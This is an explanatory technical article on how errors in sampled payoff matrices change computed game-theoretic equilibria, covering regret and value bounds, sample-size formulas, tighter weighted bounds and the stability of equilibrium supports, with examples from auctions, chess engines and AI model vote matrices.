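# How errors in an estimated payoff matrix change the computed equilibrium

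## From sampled payoffs to a computed equilibrium

Game theory studies situations in which several players each choose a strategy and each player's payoff depends on all the choices. For two players, a table can list the payoffs. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives both players' payoffs. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A solver is a program that takes a payoff table and returns an equilibrium.

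Most payoff tables in applied work are estimates, unlike the exact tables in textbooks. An analyst who wants to compare bidding programs, chess engines or language models runs them against each other a limited number of times and writes the average payoffs into the cells. These averages form the estimated matrix Â, while the expected payoffs form the true matrix A. The analyst wants to learn about A but gives the solver Â. The payoff error, τ, is the largest absolute difference between an entry of Â and the matching entry of A. When τ is small, a player who adopts the computed strategy can lose only a little, but the probabilities in that strategy may still be completely different from those in an equilibrium strategy for A.

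Here, only the analyst works with noisy payoffs, and the players know their own. This differs from global games, a separate branch of the theory in which each player observes the payoffs with noise.

### A small game

The first two rows of the table below are a worked example from Karlin and Peres's textbook *Game Theory, Alive*. Rows 3 and 4 are additions that show dominance. Each number is what the row player gains and the column player loses, so the game is zero-sum.

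| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 2 |

A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them, and its support is the pure strategies it plays with positive probability. Row 2 strictly dominates Row 4 because it pays more against both columns. It only weakly dominates Row 3, because the two pay the same against Left and Row 2 pays more against Right. Sampling error usually breaks such a tie, so in the estimated matrix Row 2 is either ahead of Row 3 in both columns or slightly behind it against Left. The weak dominance then becomes strict or disappears.

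A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' given strategies. The row player's best response is Row 1 against Left and Row 2 against Right. The column player, who wants to keep the row player's payoff low, prefers Right against Row 1 and Left against Row 2. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because in each pair one player would gain by switching.

The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability y. Row 1 gives the row player an average of 3y, and Row 2 gives y + 4(1 − y). These are equal when y = 2/3, where both rows give 2. Rows 3 and 4 give only 5/3 and 2/3 against this mixture, so they are not in the support. The same calculation for the column player's choices shows that the row player chooses Rows 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each. These mixtures form a Nash equilibrium because each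 is a best response to the other. The value of the game is 2, meaning that the row player can guarantee an average of at least 2 and the column player can hold that average to at most 2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. All Nash equilibria of such a game give the same expected payoff.

A player's regret is the most they could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the row player shifts to 0.55 on Row 1 and 0.45 on Row 2, and the column player keeps the equilibrium mixture. The row player has no regret, because both rows give an expected payoff of 2. The column player loses 2 on average with the current mixture, but would lose 2.1 with Left and 1.8 with Right, so always playing Right would reduce the loss by 0.2. In an ε-equilibrium no player's regret exceeds ε, so this pair of strategies is a 0.2-equilibrium,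 and an exact equilibrium is the case where ε is zero.

It is tempting to read a small ε as "close to an equilibrium". Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, give a game that breaks the habit. It is not zero-sum, so each cell holds two payoffs, the row player's first. With their ε set to 0.02 it looks like this:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 1.01, 1 | 500, 500 |

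At (U, L), the row player could gain 0.01 by switching to D, and the column player could gain nothing by switching, so the regret is 0.01. The only Nash equilibrium is (D, R), where both players receive 500. Regret measures what one player can gain by switching while the other's strategy stays fixed, but here the large gain comes only after the column player responds to the row player's switch by moving to R.

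Correlated equilibrium drops the assumption that players randomise separately. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying the recommendation. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is a couple choosing between two films. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the first film, 1 and 2 if both go to the second, and nothing if they go to different films. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each expects 2/3. If a fair coin picks the film for both, each expects 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the result. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a correlated equilibrium, but this coin flip doesn't correspond to any Nash equilibrium.

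### Where estimated matrices come from

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is the systematic practice of solving games from simulated play. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces it to work around the year 2000, including William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, which used simulation to estimate payoffs for bidding strategies in a supply-chain auction. The analyst estimates a payoff matrix from simulated or observed play, and the resulting game is called an empirical game. It can differ from the situation of interest because the simulator simplifies that situation, the matrix covers only some of the possible strategies, and the average payoffs contain sampling error. Running the same simulator more times reduces only the sampling error.

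An auction example from the survey shows the procedure. Three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. Each bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of their holdings. These strategies can be combined in 27 ways, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the ten 10,000 times and entered the average payoffs in the matrix. In the resulting game, 0.7 is dominated. Once it is removed, 0.5 is dominated too, and in the only pure equilibrium every bidder uses 0.3.

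Few analysts have the computing time for 10,000 runs per cell. In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, a research tournament for automated traders, a single run took seven CPU-hours. Analysts also build payoff matrices from records of games between engines. The survey describes one built from 56 saved versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, in which each payoff is the share of games one version won against another.

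People's votes between AI models are a more recent source of sampled payoffs. On Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million such votes. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, turn votes of this kind into a zero-sum game. The payoff of model j against model k is the probability that a voter prefers j minus the probability that a voter prefers k. They use a game instead of a simpler leaderboard because a population with mixed tastes can prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single score per model cannot represent.

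Votes can also come from a language model. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a three-player game in which one player chooses a prompt and the other two choose models. The payoffs are based on preference ratings from a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge. The paper warns that the judge may favour answers like its own. Collecting more ratings would not remove such a bias.

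Vote matrices have another error, which more votes do not remove. Voters see only a few of the possible pairings, and analysts often fill the gaps with a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each AI model one score and computes every win probability from the difference between two scores. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as those scores predict. On votes held back from the fitting, the predicted odds between related models are about 9% too close to even. A payoff matrix computed from these scores would have this error in the cells that compare near-copies, where the true differences are likely to be small already.

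### Growing the list of strategies

A fixed list of strategies may leave out the best reply. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a loop that extends the list automatically. A policy here is a complete way of playing the game, typically a neural network. The loop begins with one random policy per player. It simulates every combination of policies to estimate a payoff table, then passes the table to a solver, which returns a mixture over the policies so far. Each player then trains a new policy to do well against opponents drawn from that mixture. The loop adds the new policies to the table, estimates the missing payoffs by simulation, and runs the solver again. With two players and a Nash solver, PSRO becomes the older double oracle algorithm, but with simulated payoffs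 and learned responses instead of exact ones.

*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) runs each missing combination for a fixed number of episodes, which the user sets beforehand, and enters the average return in the cell. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) lists solvers that researchers have used inside the loop, including Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and a uniform distribution over the pool. The uniform distribution ignores the payoffs, so their errors don't affect it. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) uses correlated equilibrium for games with many players whose interests only partly conflict. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies PSRO to problem-solving heuristics that language models write.

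Except in the uniform case, every solve in the loop uses estimated payoffs, and the solution determines which opponents the next policy trains against. An error in an early payoff table can therefore change which policies the loop trains later. Simulating the old cells more accurately at the end will not add a policy that the loop never trained.

Even with exact payoffs, the loop can still return a solution that has regret in the full game. Wellman and colleagues reproduce a game with four strategies in which the analyst adds them one at a time and solves the smaller game at each stage. Measured against all four strategies, the regret of the successive solutions is 3, then 4, then 5, and it falls to 0 only when the analyst adds the last strategy. Since the example has no sampling error, the regret comes from strategies missing from the table, and an analyst has to account for it separately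 from τ.

### How large the error is

If one program beats another with probability p and they play n independent games without draws, the observed win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many games. The error is largest when the programs are evenly matched (p = 1/2), where it equals 0.5/√n. This maximum is 0.05 for 100 games and 0.005 for 10,000.

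The standard error depends on the scale of the payoffs. Ma and colleagues' payoffs range from −1 to 1, while a win rate ranges from 0 to 1, so the same hundred comparisons give a standard error of up to 0.1, twice the maximum for a win rate. For payoffs in money or points, the standard error is the standard deviation of a single run's payoff divided by √n, where n is the number of runs.

A standard error describes the error in a typical cell, but τ is the largest error in the whole table, which tends to be greater in larger tables. The 56 AlphaZero versions form 1,540 pairings. With 100 games per pairing and most pairings close to even, about 70 of the win rates should be off by more than two standard errors. The worst would probably be off by more than three, which would make τ at least 0.15.

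Whether an error of a given size changes the equilibrium depends on the gaps between payoffs in the table. In the auction game, when all three bidders use the fraction 0.3, each earns 51.5, and a bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2. After 10,000 runs, sampling error seems unlikely to reverse that gap of 7.3. But when all three use 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who alone switches to 0.3 earns 36.9. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 10 across runs, for example, each average would have a standard error of 0.1, as large as the gap between them. If the two numbers were reversed, "everyone bids 0.5" would become a second pure equilibrium, in which each bidder earns much less. The data therefore support the equilibrium at 0.3 far better than they support the claim that it is the only one.

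### Regret, value and distribution

If sampling turns the 3 in the small game into 3.1 and every other entry is exact, the solver puts probability 0.492 on Row 1 instead of 0.5, and 0.656 on Left instead of 0.667. The computed value is 2.033 instead of 2. If the players used these mixtures in the true game, the larger of their two regrets would be about 0.03.

Suppose a player has two rows with payoffs of 0.51 and 0.50 against every column, and the estimates reverse their order. The computed strategy then puts all its weight on the worse row instead of the better one, and the player loses 0.01 by following it. The regret and the value barely change, but the distribution changes as much as possible, so an analyst has to assess each of the three separately.

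For someone who intends to play the computed strategy, or to deploy an agent that does, what matters is mostly the strategy's regret in the true game. In that game, any exact equilibrium of Â has regret at most twice the payoff error.

The change in the game's value matters to someone who wants to know what a contest is worth to a player. It makes sense as a measure of error mainly for zero-sum games, where all equilibria give a player the same payoff. For vote matrices, however, it is uninformative. Each preference for model j over model k counts equally against k, so the matrix is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two models flips the sign of the payoff. *Game Theory, Alive* proves that every zero-sum game with an antisymmetric matrix has value 0. An estimated matrix with the same symmetry also has value 0, however bad the estimates are, so a correct value is no evidence that anything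 else is correct.

Anyone who interprets the equilibrium probabilities needs to know how far the distribution moves. Ma and colleagues treat the models in the equilibrium's support as the winners, so a tiny difference in payoffs can change which models win by moving them into or out of the support. This can happen even when the regret is small and the value is stable.

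## Bounding what the error can cost

The payoff error τ limits how much regret the computed strategies can have in the true game. In a zero-sum game it also limits how wrong the computed value can be. Both proofs are short and assume only that each entry of A is within τ of the matching entry of Â.

### Regret of at most 2τ

In a game with any number of players, let u(s) be one player's true expected payoff when the players use the strategies in s, and let û(s) be that player's expected payoff according to Â. The two differ by at most τ, even if the strategies are mixed, because both average the cells of their payoff tables with the same weights, and corresponding cells differ by at most τ.

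Now let s be an exact equilibrium of Â, and let s′ be what results when the player switches to another strategy while the others keep theirs. Then

u(s′) ≤ û(s′) + τ ≤ û(s) + τ ≤ u(s) + 2τ.

The middle step holds because no player gains by switching in Â. Each outer step swaps a true payoff for its estimate, or the reverse, and adds at most τ. So no player can gain more than 2τ by switching in the true game, which makes s a 2τ-equilibrium of A. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues proved this for payoff tables built from samples. If the solver stops at an approximate equilibrium with regret ε in Â, the bound becomes 2τ + ε.

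The factor of 2 cannot be lowered. Suppose two strategies truly earn 0.52 and 0.48 against every opposing strategy, and both are estimated at 0.50. Each estimate is then off by 0.02, so τ is 0.02. The solver may pick the worse strategy, which would give a regret of 0.04, or 2τ.

The proof also works with the two matrices exchanged, so an exact equilibrium of A has regret at most 2τ in Â. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) combines the two directions to show that the 2τ-equilibria of Â include every equilibrium of A and all have regret at most 4τ in A. The exact equilibria of Â may not include every equilibrium of A, because a small error can remove a true equilibrium as well as create a false one. An analyst who must not miss a true equilibrium therefore has to look for all the 2τ-equilibria of Â.

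Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, note that the theory also applies to correlated equilibria.

### Values and equilibrium payoffs

A player in a zero-sum game may also want to know the payoff they would get from the computed mixture against an opponent who departs from the computed equilibrium.

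Let v be the value of the true game A. The row player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least v in A. The same strategy guarantees at least v − τ in Â, since no expected payoff falls by more than τ, so the value of Â is at least v − τ. The same argument with A and Â exchanged gives an upper bound of v + τ, so the two values differ by at most τ.

The same reasoning bounds the loss of a player who uses the computed mixture. The mixture guarantees the value of Â in the estimated game, so in the true game it guarantees at least that value minus τ, which is at least v − 2τ.

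If every entry is too high by τ, the value rises by the full τ. The equilibrium stays the same, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change how the strategies compare.

Equilibrium payoffs in games that are not zero-sum have no comparable guarantee. Suppose that in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's game, sampling turns the row player's 1.01 at (D, L) into 0.99, just below the 1 at (U, L). This 0.02 error makes (U, L) an equilibrium of Â, and a solver that returns it reports payoffs of 1 instead of 500. The 2τ theorem still holds, since the true regret at (U, L) is only 0.01.

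In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium payoff equals the most that a player can guarantee alone, and small errors change that amount only slightly. Cousins and colleagues show that it changes by at most τ in every game, zero-sum or not. Outside zero-sum games, however, an equilibrium payoff can be far higher than what the players can guarantee for themselves. It depends on which strategy profiles count as equilibria, and a tiny error can change which ones do.

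### From sample counts to τ

Nobody can compute τ itself without knowing A, but the number of runs behind each average gives a limit that holds with high probability. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent payoffs that all lie in an interval of width c. The probability that the average misses its expected value by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2nτ²/c²). If the matrix has N entries, the probability that at least one of them misses by that much is at most N times as large. This last step is called the union bound. Setting the total to δ and solving for n gives

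n = c² ln(2N/δ) / (2τ²).

A table of win rates for 14 strategies against 14 has 196 entries between 0 and 1. To have 95% confidence that every entry is within 0.02 of its true value, the analyst sets δ = 0.05. Then ln(2 × 196/0.05) is about 8.97, and dividing by 2 × 0.02² gives about 11,200 games per entry, or 2.2 million in total. The computed equilibrium then has a regret of at most 0.04, or four percentage points of win rate.

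In this formula, the number of games depends much more on precision than on table size. Halving τ still quadruples the number of games, while doubling the number of entries adds fewer than 900 games per entry. The number of games also grows with the square of the payoff range, so Ma and colleagues' vote payoffs, which have twice the range of a win rate, need four times as many samples for the same τ.

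With fewer runs, the guarantee soon becomes too weak to use. For the 1,540 pairings between AlphaZero versions, playing 100 games each would give a 95% limit on τ of about 0.23 and a regret bound of 0.47. The limit on τ is well above the likely error of about 0.15 because the formula must hold for any distribution of payoffs in the interval.

Tuyls and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real data. They had 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairings among three versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The union bound gives about 77% confidence that all three win rates are within 0.15 of the truth, which makes the computed equilibrium only a 0.3-equilibrium. Applying the bound to six entries with 63 games each, instead of three pairings with their actual counts, lowers the confidence to about 30%.

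Their poker example is harder still, because each payoff can range from −13 to 13. The game has three strategies per player and 18 payoffs to estimate, each from 100 samples. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a bound on τ of about 4.7, which is more than the gap between either player's highest and lowest estimated payoff. Tuyls and colleagues calculated that reducing τ to 0.05 would take at least 886,000 samples per joint action.

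Their formula multiplies the probabilities that the entries are accurate, which assumes the entries are independent. The union bound doesn't need this assumption, and for the 196 win rates it requires only about 30 extra games per entry. Entries are not independent when an analyst uses the same random conditions in every cell, for instance by drawing one set of bidders' private values and running every combination of bidding strategies on it. The union bound still holds in that case, provided the runs within each cell are independent.

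Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the largest variance possible within the payoff range. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) replaces it with a bound that uses the variance observed in the samples. Suppose 80% of the games between two chess programs are draws worth half a point, and wins and losses are equally common. The variance of the score is then 0.05 instead of the maximum of 0.25. If every pairing in the 196-entry table is like this and the analyst knows the variance in advance, a bound given by Cousins and colleagues reduces the requirement from 11,200 games per entry to about 2,500. Estimating the variance from the same games requires somewhat more. Evenly matched programs that never draw have the maximum variance, so using the variance doesn't reduce the number of games needed for them.

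### Weighting errors by the opponent's mixture

The 2τ bound depends on the largest error in the table, even if that error affects no player's choice. This is a particular problem for *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026), which studies simulated contests between attackers and defenders of computer networks. Its method simulates only some of the entries and fills in the others with a learned model's predictions. Some predictions are far off, which makes 2τ large even when the computed equilibrium is good.

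They tighten the bound for two-player games by asking how an error reaches a player's regret. Let p be the row player's computed mixture and q the column player's. The row player's payoff from row i is an average over the columns, weighted by q. The error in that payoff is therefore at most

eᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼ |Âᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ|.

A column that the opponent never plays has qⱼ = 0, so its errors drop out however large they are. Repeating the earlier proof with eᵢ in place of τ gives

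regret ≤ maxᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ ≤ 2 maxᵢ eᵢ ≤ 2τ.

In the first expression, maxᵢ eᵢ accounts for error in the row the player might switch to, and Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ accounts for error in the rows the player already uses.

The absolute values still discard the direction of each error, and direction matters. Let dᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼ (Âᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ), which is positive when the estimates overstate row i's payoff against q. In Â, row i pays no more than the mixture p. Row i's true payoff is its estimate minus dᵢ, and the true payoff of p is its estimate minus Σₖ pₖdₖ. The true gain from switching to row i is therefore at most Σₖ pₖdₖ − dᵢ, and taking the largest such gain gives the signed bound:

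regret ≤ Σₖ pₖdₖ + maxᵢ (−dᵢ).

Errors in the estimates can raise the row player's bound by overstating what the current mixture earns or understating what another row would earn. The opposite errors do not raise it, and overestimates and underestimates in the same row partly cancel. The column player's bound works the same way, with rows and columns exchanged.

The next table shows the first three rows of the small game from the previous section, with a third column added. Each cell gives the row player's estimated payoff, followed by the true payoff in brackets.

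| | Left | Right | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 (2.7) | 0 (0) | 5 (5) |
| Row 2 | 1 (1) | 4 (4.3) | 5 (5) |
| Row 3 | 1 (1.3) | 3 (3.3) | 6 (9) |

The column player wants low payoffs and never plays Third, which is worse than Left in every row. The solver returns the same mixtures as before: the row player plays Rows 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, and the column player plays Left with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3. The largest payoff error is 3, in the bottom right cell, and no other error exceeds 0.3.

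Weighted by the column player's mixture, the errors eᵢ are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for the three rows. The signed errors dᵢ are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. The row player's regret then has these bounds:

| Bound | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2τ | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Weighted, doubled | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weighted, two terms | 0.3 + 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Signed | 0.05 + 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Actual regret | 2.1 − 1.95 | 0.15 |

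The signed bound is still too high because it is calculated as if Row 3 had tied with Rows 1 and 2 in the estimated game. Row 3 was behind by 1/3, so an understatement of 0.3 isn't enough to make it the best reply. The best true reply is Row 2, which earns 2.1 while the computed mixture earns 1.95, so the row player's regret is 0.15. The column player's regret is only 0.1, so the pair of mixtures is a 0.15-equilibrium of the true game.

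The large error affects neither player's regret because neither its row nor its column is in a support. An error in the top right cell would not affect the row player's regret, but it could affect the column player's by making Third look better or worse than it is, since the row player plays Row 1 half the time. If the players have m and n strategies and use s and t of them, respectively, then mt + ns − st cells can affect at least one player's regret. That is 8 of the 9 cells here, but only 52 of 196 if each player has 14 strategies and uses two. The remaining cells can still influence which equilibrium the solver finds.

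Lanier and colleagues measured how much the refinements tighten the standard bound on three synthetic games with 21 strategies per player, whose true payoffs they knew. Across 240 runs, they simulated between 5% and 70% of each matrix and filled in the rest with predictions. Every bound held in every run. The signed bound averaged 0.25 times the standard bound, compared with 0.47 for the doubled weighted bound and 0.33 for the two-term version. In the median run, the standard bound was 11.4 times the actual regret, and the signed bound was 2.3 times.

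These figures include the regret that the solver left in Â. Without that term, the signed bound failed on three runs of a game about allocating soldiers to battlefields, each time by less than the solver's regret. A tight bound leaves little margin for such an error, so an analyst who uses one should compute the solver's regret in Â and add it to the bound.

The measured gain is probably larger than it would be for an ordinary matrix. Lanier and colleagues' method deliberately leaves large errors in cells that the equilibrium doesn't use, and the weights remove those errors. If every cell has the same number of runs, the largest error may well be in a played column.

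### A certificate without the true matrix

The weighted and signed bounds contain Â − A, so an analyst can compute them only in test games with known payoffs. A further result, which the paper calls an optimistic certificate, doesn't require the true payoffs. The paper's conclusion describes its tighter bounds this way, but the description is correct only for the certificate.

The certificate relies on the asymmetry in the signed bound. Overstating what a player could earn by switching can only make the bound on regret larger, so it is safe. For the row player, the calculation goes as follows:

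1. Fill every cell that nobody has simulated with the highest possible payoff, and keep the sample averages elsewhere.
2. Compute what each row would earn against q in this optimistic matrix, and take the largest result.
3. Subtract the estimated payoff of the current mixture. The analyst must have simulated every cell where a played row meets a played column, because a prediction there could overstate this payoff.
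4. Add 2ζ, where ζ is an error limit that holds for all the sample averages at once with the chosen confidence.

The analyst repeats the calculation for the column player, using that player's payoffs, and takes the larger of the two results. Lanier and colleagues also add the solver's regret, although their proof shows that the bound holds without it. Their ζ is somewhat wider than Hoeffding's limit because it must stay valid even when the analyst uses earlier results to choose which cells to simulate.

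In the 3×3 game, the analyst could skip the bottom right cell and the certificate would be only 2ζ, because that cell's optimistic value has zero weight for both players. If 9 is the highest possible payoff, skipping Row 3 against Left would raise the certificate to 5 + 2ζ, because Row 3 would appear to earn 9 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 7 against the computed mixture, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 2.

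When the analyst has simulated every cell and the solution is exact, the certificate equals 2ζ, the standard bound with ζ in place of τ, so its advantage is that it still applies when some cells have not been simulated. Lanier and colleagues use the underlying bounds in a sampling method that concentrates simulation on the cells most likely to affect the equilibrium.

The certificate held in all 48 test runs, but its values were high. With four simulator runs per cell, it averaged about 0.94 of the payoff range on two games and 0.52 on the third, while the actual regret averaged between 0.02 and 0.06. Sampling error alone accounted for 0.48. The rest came mainly from the solver returning different supports than expected, which left some relevant cells without simulations.

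More runs per cell reduce the sampling part, at a steep price. In the two games where only 80 of the 441 cells matter, the costs are these:

| Certified regret | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

For comparison, simulating every cell of the matrix four times takes 1,764 runs. The run counts for the certificates assume noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the payoff range. If a game can only end in a win or a loss and the opponents are equal, the standard deviation is half the range, so the same certificates would take about 25 times as many runs.

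### No limit on the distribution

Every bound so far limits a payoff or a difference between payoffs, not the distance between the computed mixture and an equilibrium mixture of the true game.

The true equilibria lie among the 2τ-equilibria of Â, but that set can contain every possible distribution. If each player's estimated payoffs all lie within 2τ of one another, no player can gain more than 2τ by switching, whatever the players do. With 196 win rates and 100 games for each, the 95% limit on τ is about 0.21. This result then rules out no pair of mixtures if all the estimated win rates fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

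More runs shrink the set by ruling out clearly worse strategies, but they cannot settle a choice between equally good ones. Suppose a pool of programs contains two exact copies of a program that the true equilibrium uses. Any division of that program's probability between the copies is also an equilibrium of the true game. Sampling error gives the copies slightly different payoffs in Â, so the solver may assign all of that probability to one copy. A fresh set of games could reverse the choice, however small τ is.

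## Checking whether the solution would survive the error

In many games, the gaps between the payoffs are large compared with τ, so the computed distribution can't change much. An analyst can often confirm this using only Â and an upper bound on τ.

### Dominance and strict equilibria

The table shows the row player's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. The column player's payoffs mirror them.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
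|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defect pays 2 more than Cooperate if the opponent cooperates and 1 more if the opponent defects, so it strictly dominates Cooperate. The smaller difference, 1, is the margin. Sampling can shift each payoff by up to τ, which changes the difference between two payoffs by at most 2τ. Any τ below 0.5 therefore leaves Defect dominant and the solution unchanged. Likewise, if the margin in the estimated matrix Â exceeds 2τ, Defect is also dominant in the true matrix A. When the two payoffs have different error limits, the sum of those limits replaces 2τ.

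*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2017) works through a larger case, the public goods game. Two players each contribute a whole number of dollars from 0 to n − 1, and each gets back 75 cents for every dollar in the pot, so a player loses 25 cents on each dollar they contribute. Dividing all payoffs by n keeps their range below 1, and contributing nothing then beats every other choice by at least 0.25/n. The equilibrium in which nobody contributes therefore survives any error below 1/(8n), or 0.0125 when n is 10. The paper also shows that an error slightly above 1/(4n) in a single payoff can make one player switch entirely from contributing nothing to contributing a dollar. Errors of opposite sign in two payoffs can do the same if they are above 1/(8n), so the margin test gives the exact threshold here.

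The threshold depends on how finely the analyst divides the choices. With 100 possible contributions instead of 10, it falls to 0.00125, although the incentives are essentially the same. Adding intermediate versions of a strategy to an empirical game should shrink the margins for the same reason.

A dominant strategy offers little protection against errors if its margin is tiny. Another of Balcan and Braverman's examples is a zero-sum game in which the row player's payoffs are 1 and 0.99 in the first row and 0.99 and 0.98 in the second. Each player has a dominant strategy, but an error of 0.02 can make each player's other strategy dominant.

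A pure equilibrium can pass a similar test even when no strategy dominates another. It is strict if each player would lose by switching alone, and its margin is the smallest such loss. If the margin exceeds 2τ, the same pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the true game. With two players and 14 strategies each, the check takes only 26 comparisons, because only the payoffs that one player can reach by switching alone matter. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies equilibria that remain exactly the same under every sufficiently small change to a game, and strict equilibria are its main example.

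A large margin at one equilibrium doesn't rule out others. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's game, a player who switches away from the equilibrium (D, R) loses at least 499, so the equilibrium survives any error below 249.5. Yet in the previous section, an error of 0.02 created a second equilibrium at (U, L). To rule out other pure equilibria, the analyst can check that in every other cell of Â some player would gain more than 2τ by switching. This check doesn't rule out mixed equilibria, but repeatedly deleting dominated strategies does, provided that every deletion has a margin above 2τ and only one strategy per player remains.

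### Mixed equilibria keep their support but drift

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and in equilibrium both players choose heads half the time. Suppose the estimated payoff for two heads is 1 + e instead of 1. The row player's probability of heads, p, must make the column player indifferent between the two sides of the coin:

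p(1 + e) − (1 − p) = −p + (1 − p).

This gives p = 2/(4 + e). With e = 0.1, p falls from 0.5 to 0.488, and the column player's probability of heads falls by the same amount. Both players still play both heads and tails.

Almost any error moves a mixed equilibrium a little, because its probabilities depend on the exact sizes of the payoffs. The support is less sensitive. In matching pennies, it depends only on which payoff is larger in each row and column. The two payoffs in each row and column differ by 2, so errors below 1 in the individual payoffs cannot change the support.

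When some strategies are unused, the analyst must also check that they stay unused. In the small game from the first section, the row player mixes Row 1 (payoffs 3 and 0) and Row 2 (payoffs 1 and 4). Row 3 (payoffs 1 and 3) ties with Row 2 against Left, but a mixture of one-sixth Row 1 and five-sixths Row 2 yields 1/3 more than Row 3 against both columns. Row 3 therefore stays unused for any error below 1/6, and so does Row 4, which is worse still. The comparisons between Rows 1 and 2 allow errors of up to 1, so 1/6 is the threshold for the whole solution. At any larger τ, errors that raise Row 3 and lower the first two rows bring Row 3 into the support.

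This equilibrium is quasi-strict, meaning that each player uses every pure strategy that is a best reply to the other's mixture. Rows 3 and 4 earn less than the game's value of 2, so they aren't best replies. A strict equilibrium is the special case in which each player has only one best reply.

Viossat (2009), in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, gives a short proof that a quasi-strict equilibrium keeps its support under small errors if it is the game's only equilibrium. The computed strategies have regret of at most 2τ in the true game, so as τ shrinks they must approach the only pair of strategies with no regret, which is the true equilibrium. Once τ is small enough, every strategy that the true equilibrium uses has positive probability in the computed one. Every strategy that earns strictly less than those still does, so its probability is zero. A quasi-strict equilibrium leaves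 no other strategies to consider, so the supports match. If an unused strategy tied with the used ones, neither argument would apply to it, and it could enter the support after a tiny error.

If a two-player game has only one Nash equilibrium, the quasi-strict condition doesn't need a separate check. Viossat credits Mathijs Jansen with proving in 1981 that this equilibrium is always quasi-strict, and that every game close enough to that game also has only one equilibrium. The theorem gives no bound on how close the games must be.

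The result fails with three players. Viossat gives an example, supplied by Eilon Solan, in which player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses West or East. Each cell lists the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Left, West | Right, West | Left, East | Right, East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 − e | 1, 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

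When e = 0, the only equilibrium is (Top, Left, West), where everyone receives 1. Any one player could switch and still receive 1, so the equilibrium isn't quasi-strict. When e is slightly positive, player 3 would lose e by switching to East, so West remains a best response as long as player 1 plays Bottom with probability at most e/(1 + e). Player 1 earns 1 with either row, and player 2 still has no reason to leave Left. Every probability of Bottom from 0 up to that limit gives an equilibrium, so the game now has a continuum of equilibria.

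The damage is smaller than it sounds. With e = 0.01, these equilibria put at most 0.0099 on Bottom, so all of them are close to the original. If a finite game has only one equilibrium, the convergence argument above keeps every computed equilibrium near it for small enough τ, with any number of players. The error in this example changes the number of equilibria and the support, while the probabilities hardly move. (A unique correlated equilibrium, as Viossat also proved, remains unique under small errors with any number of players.)

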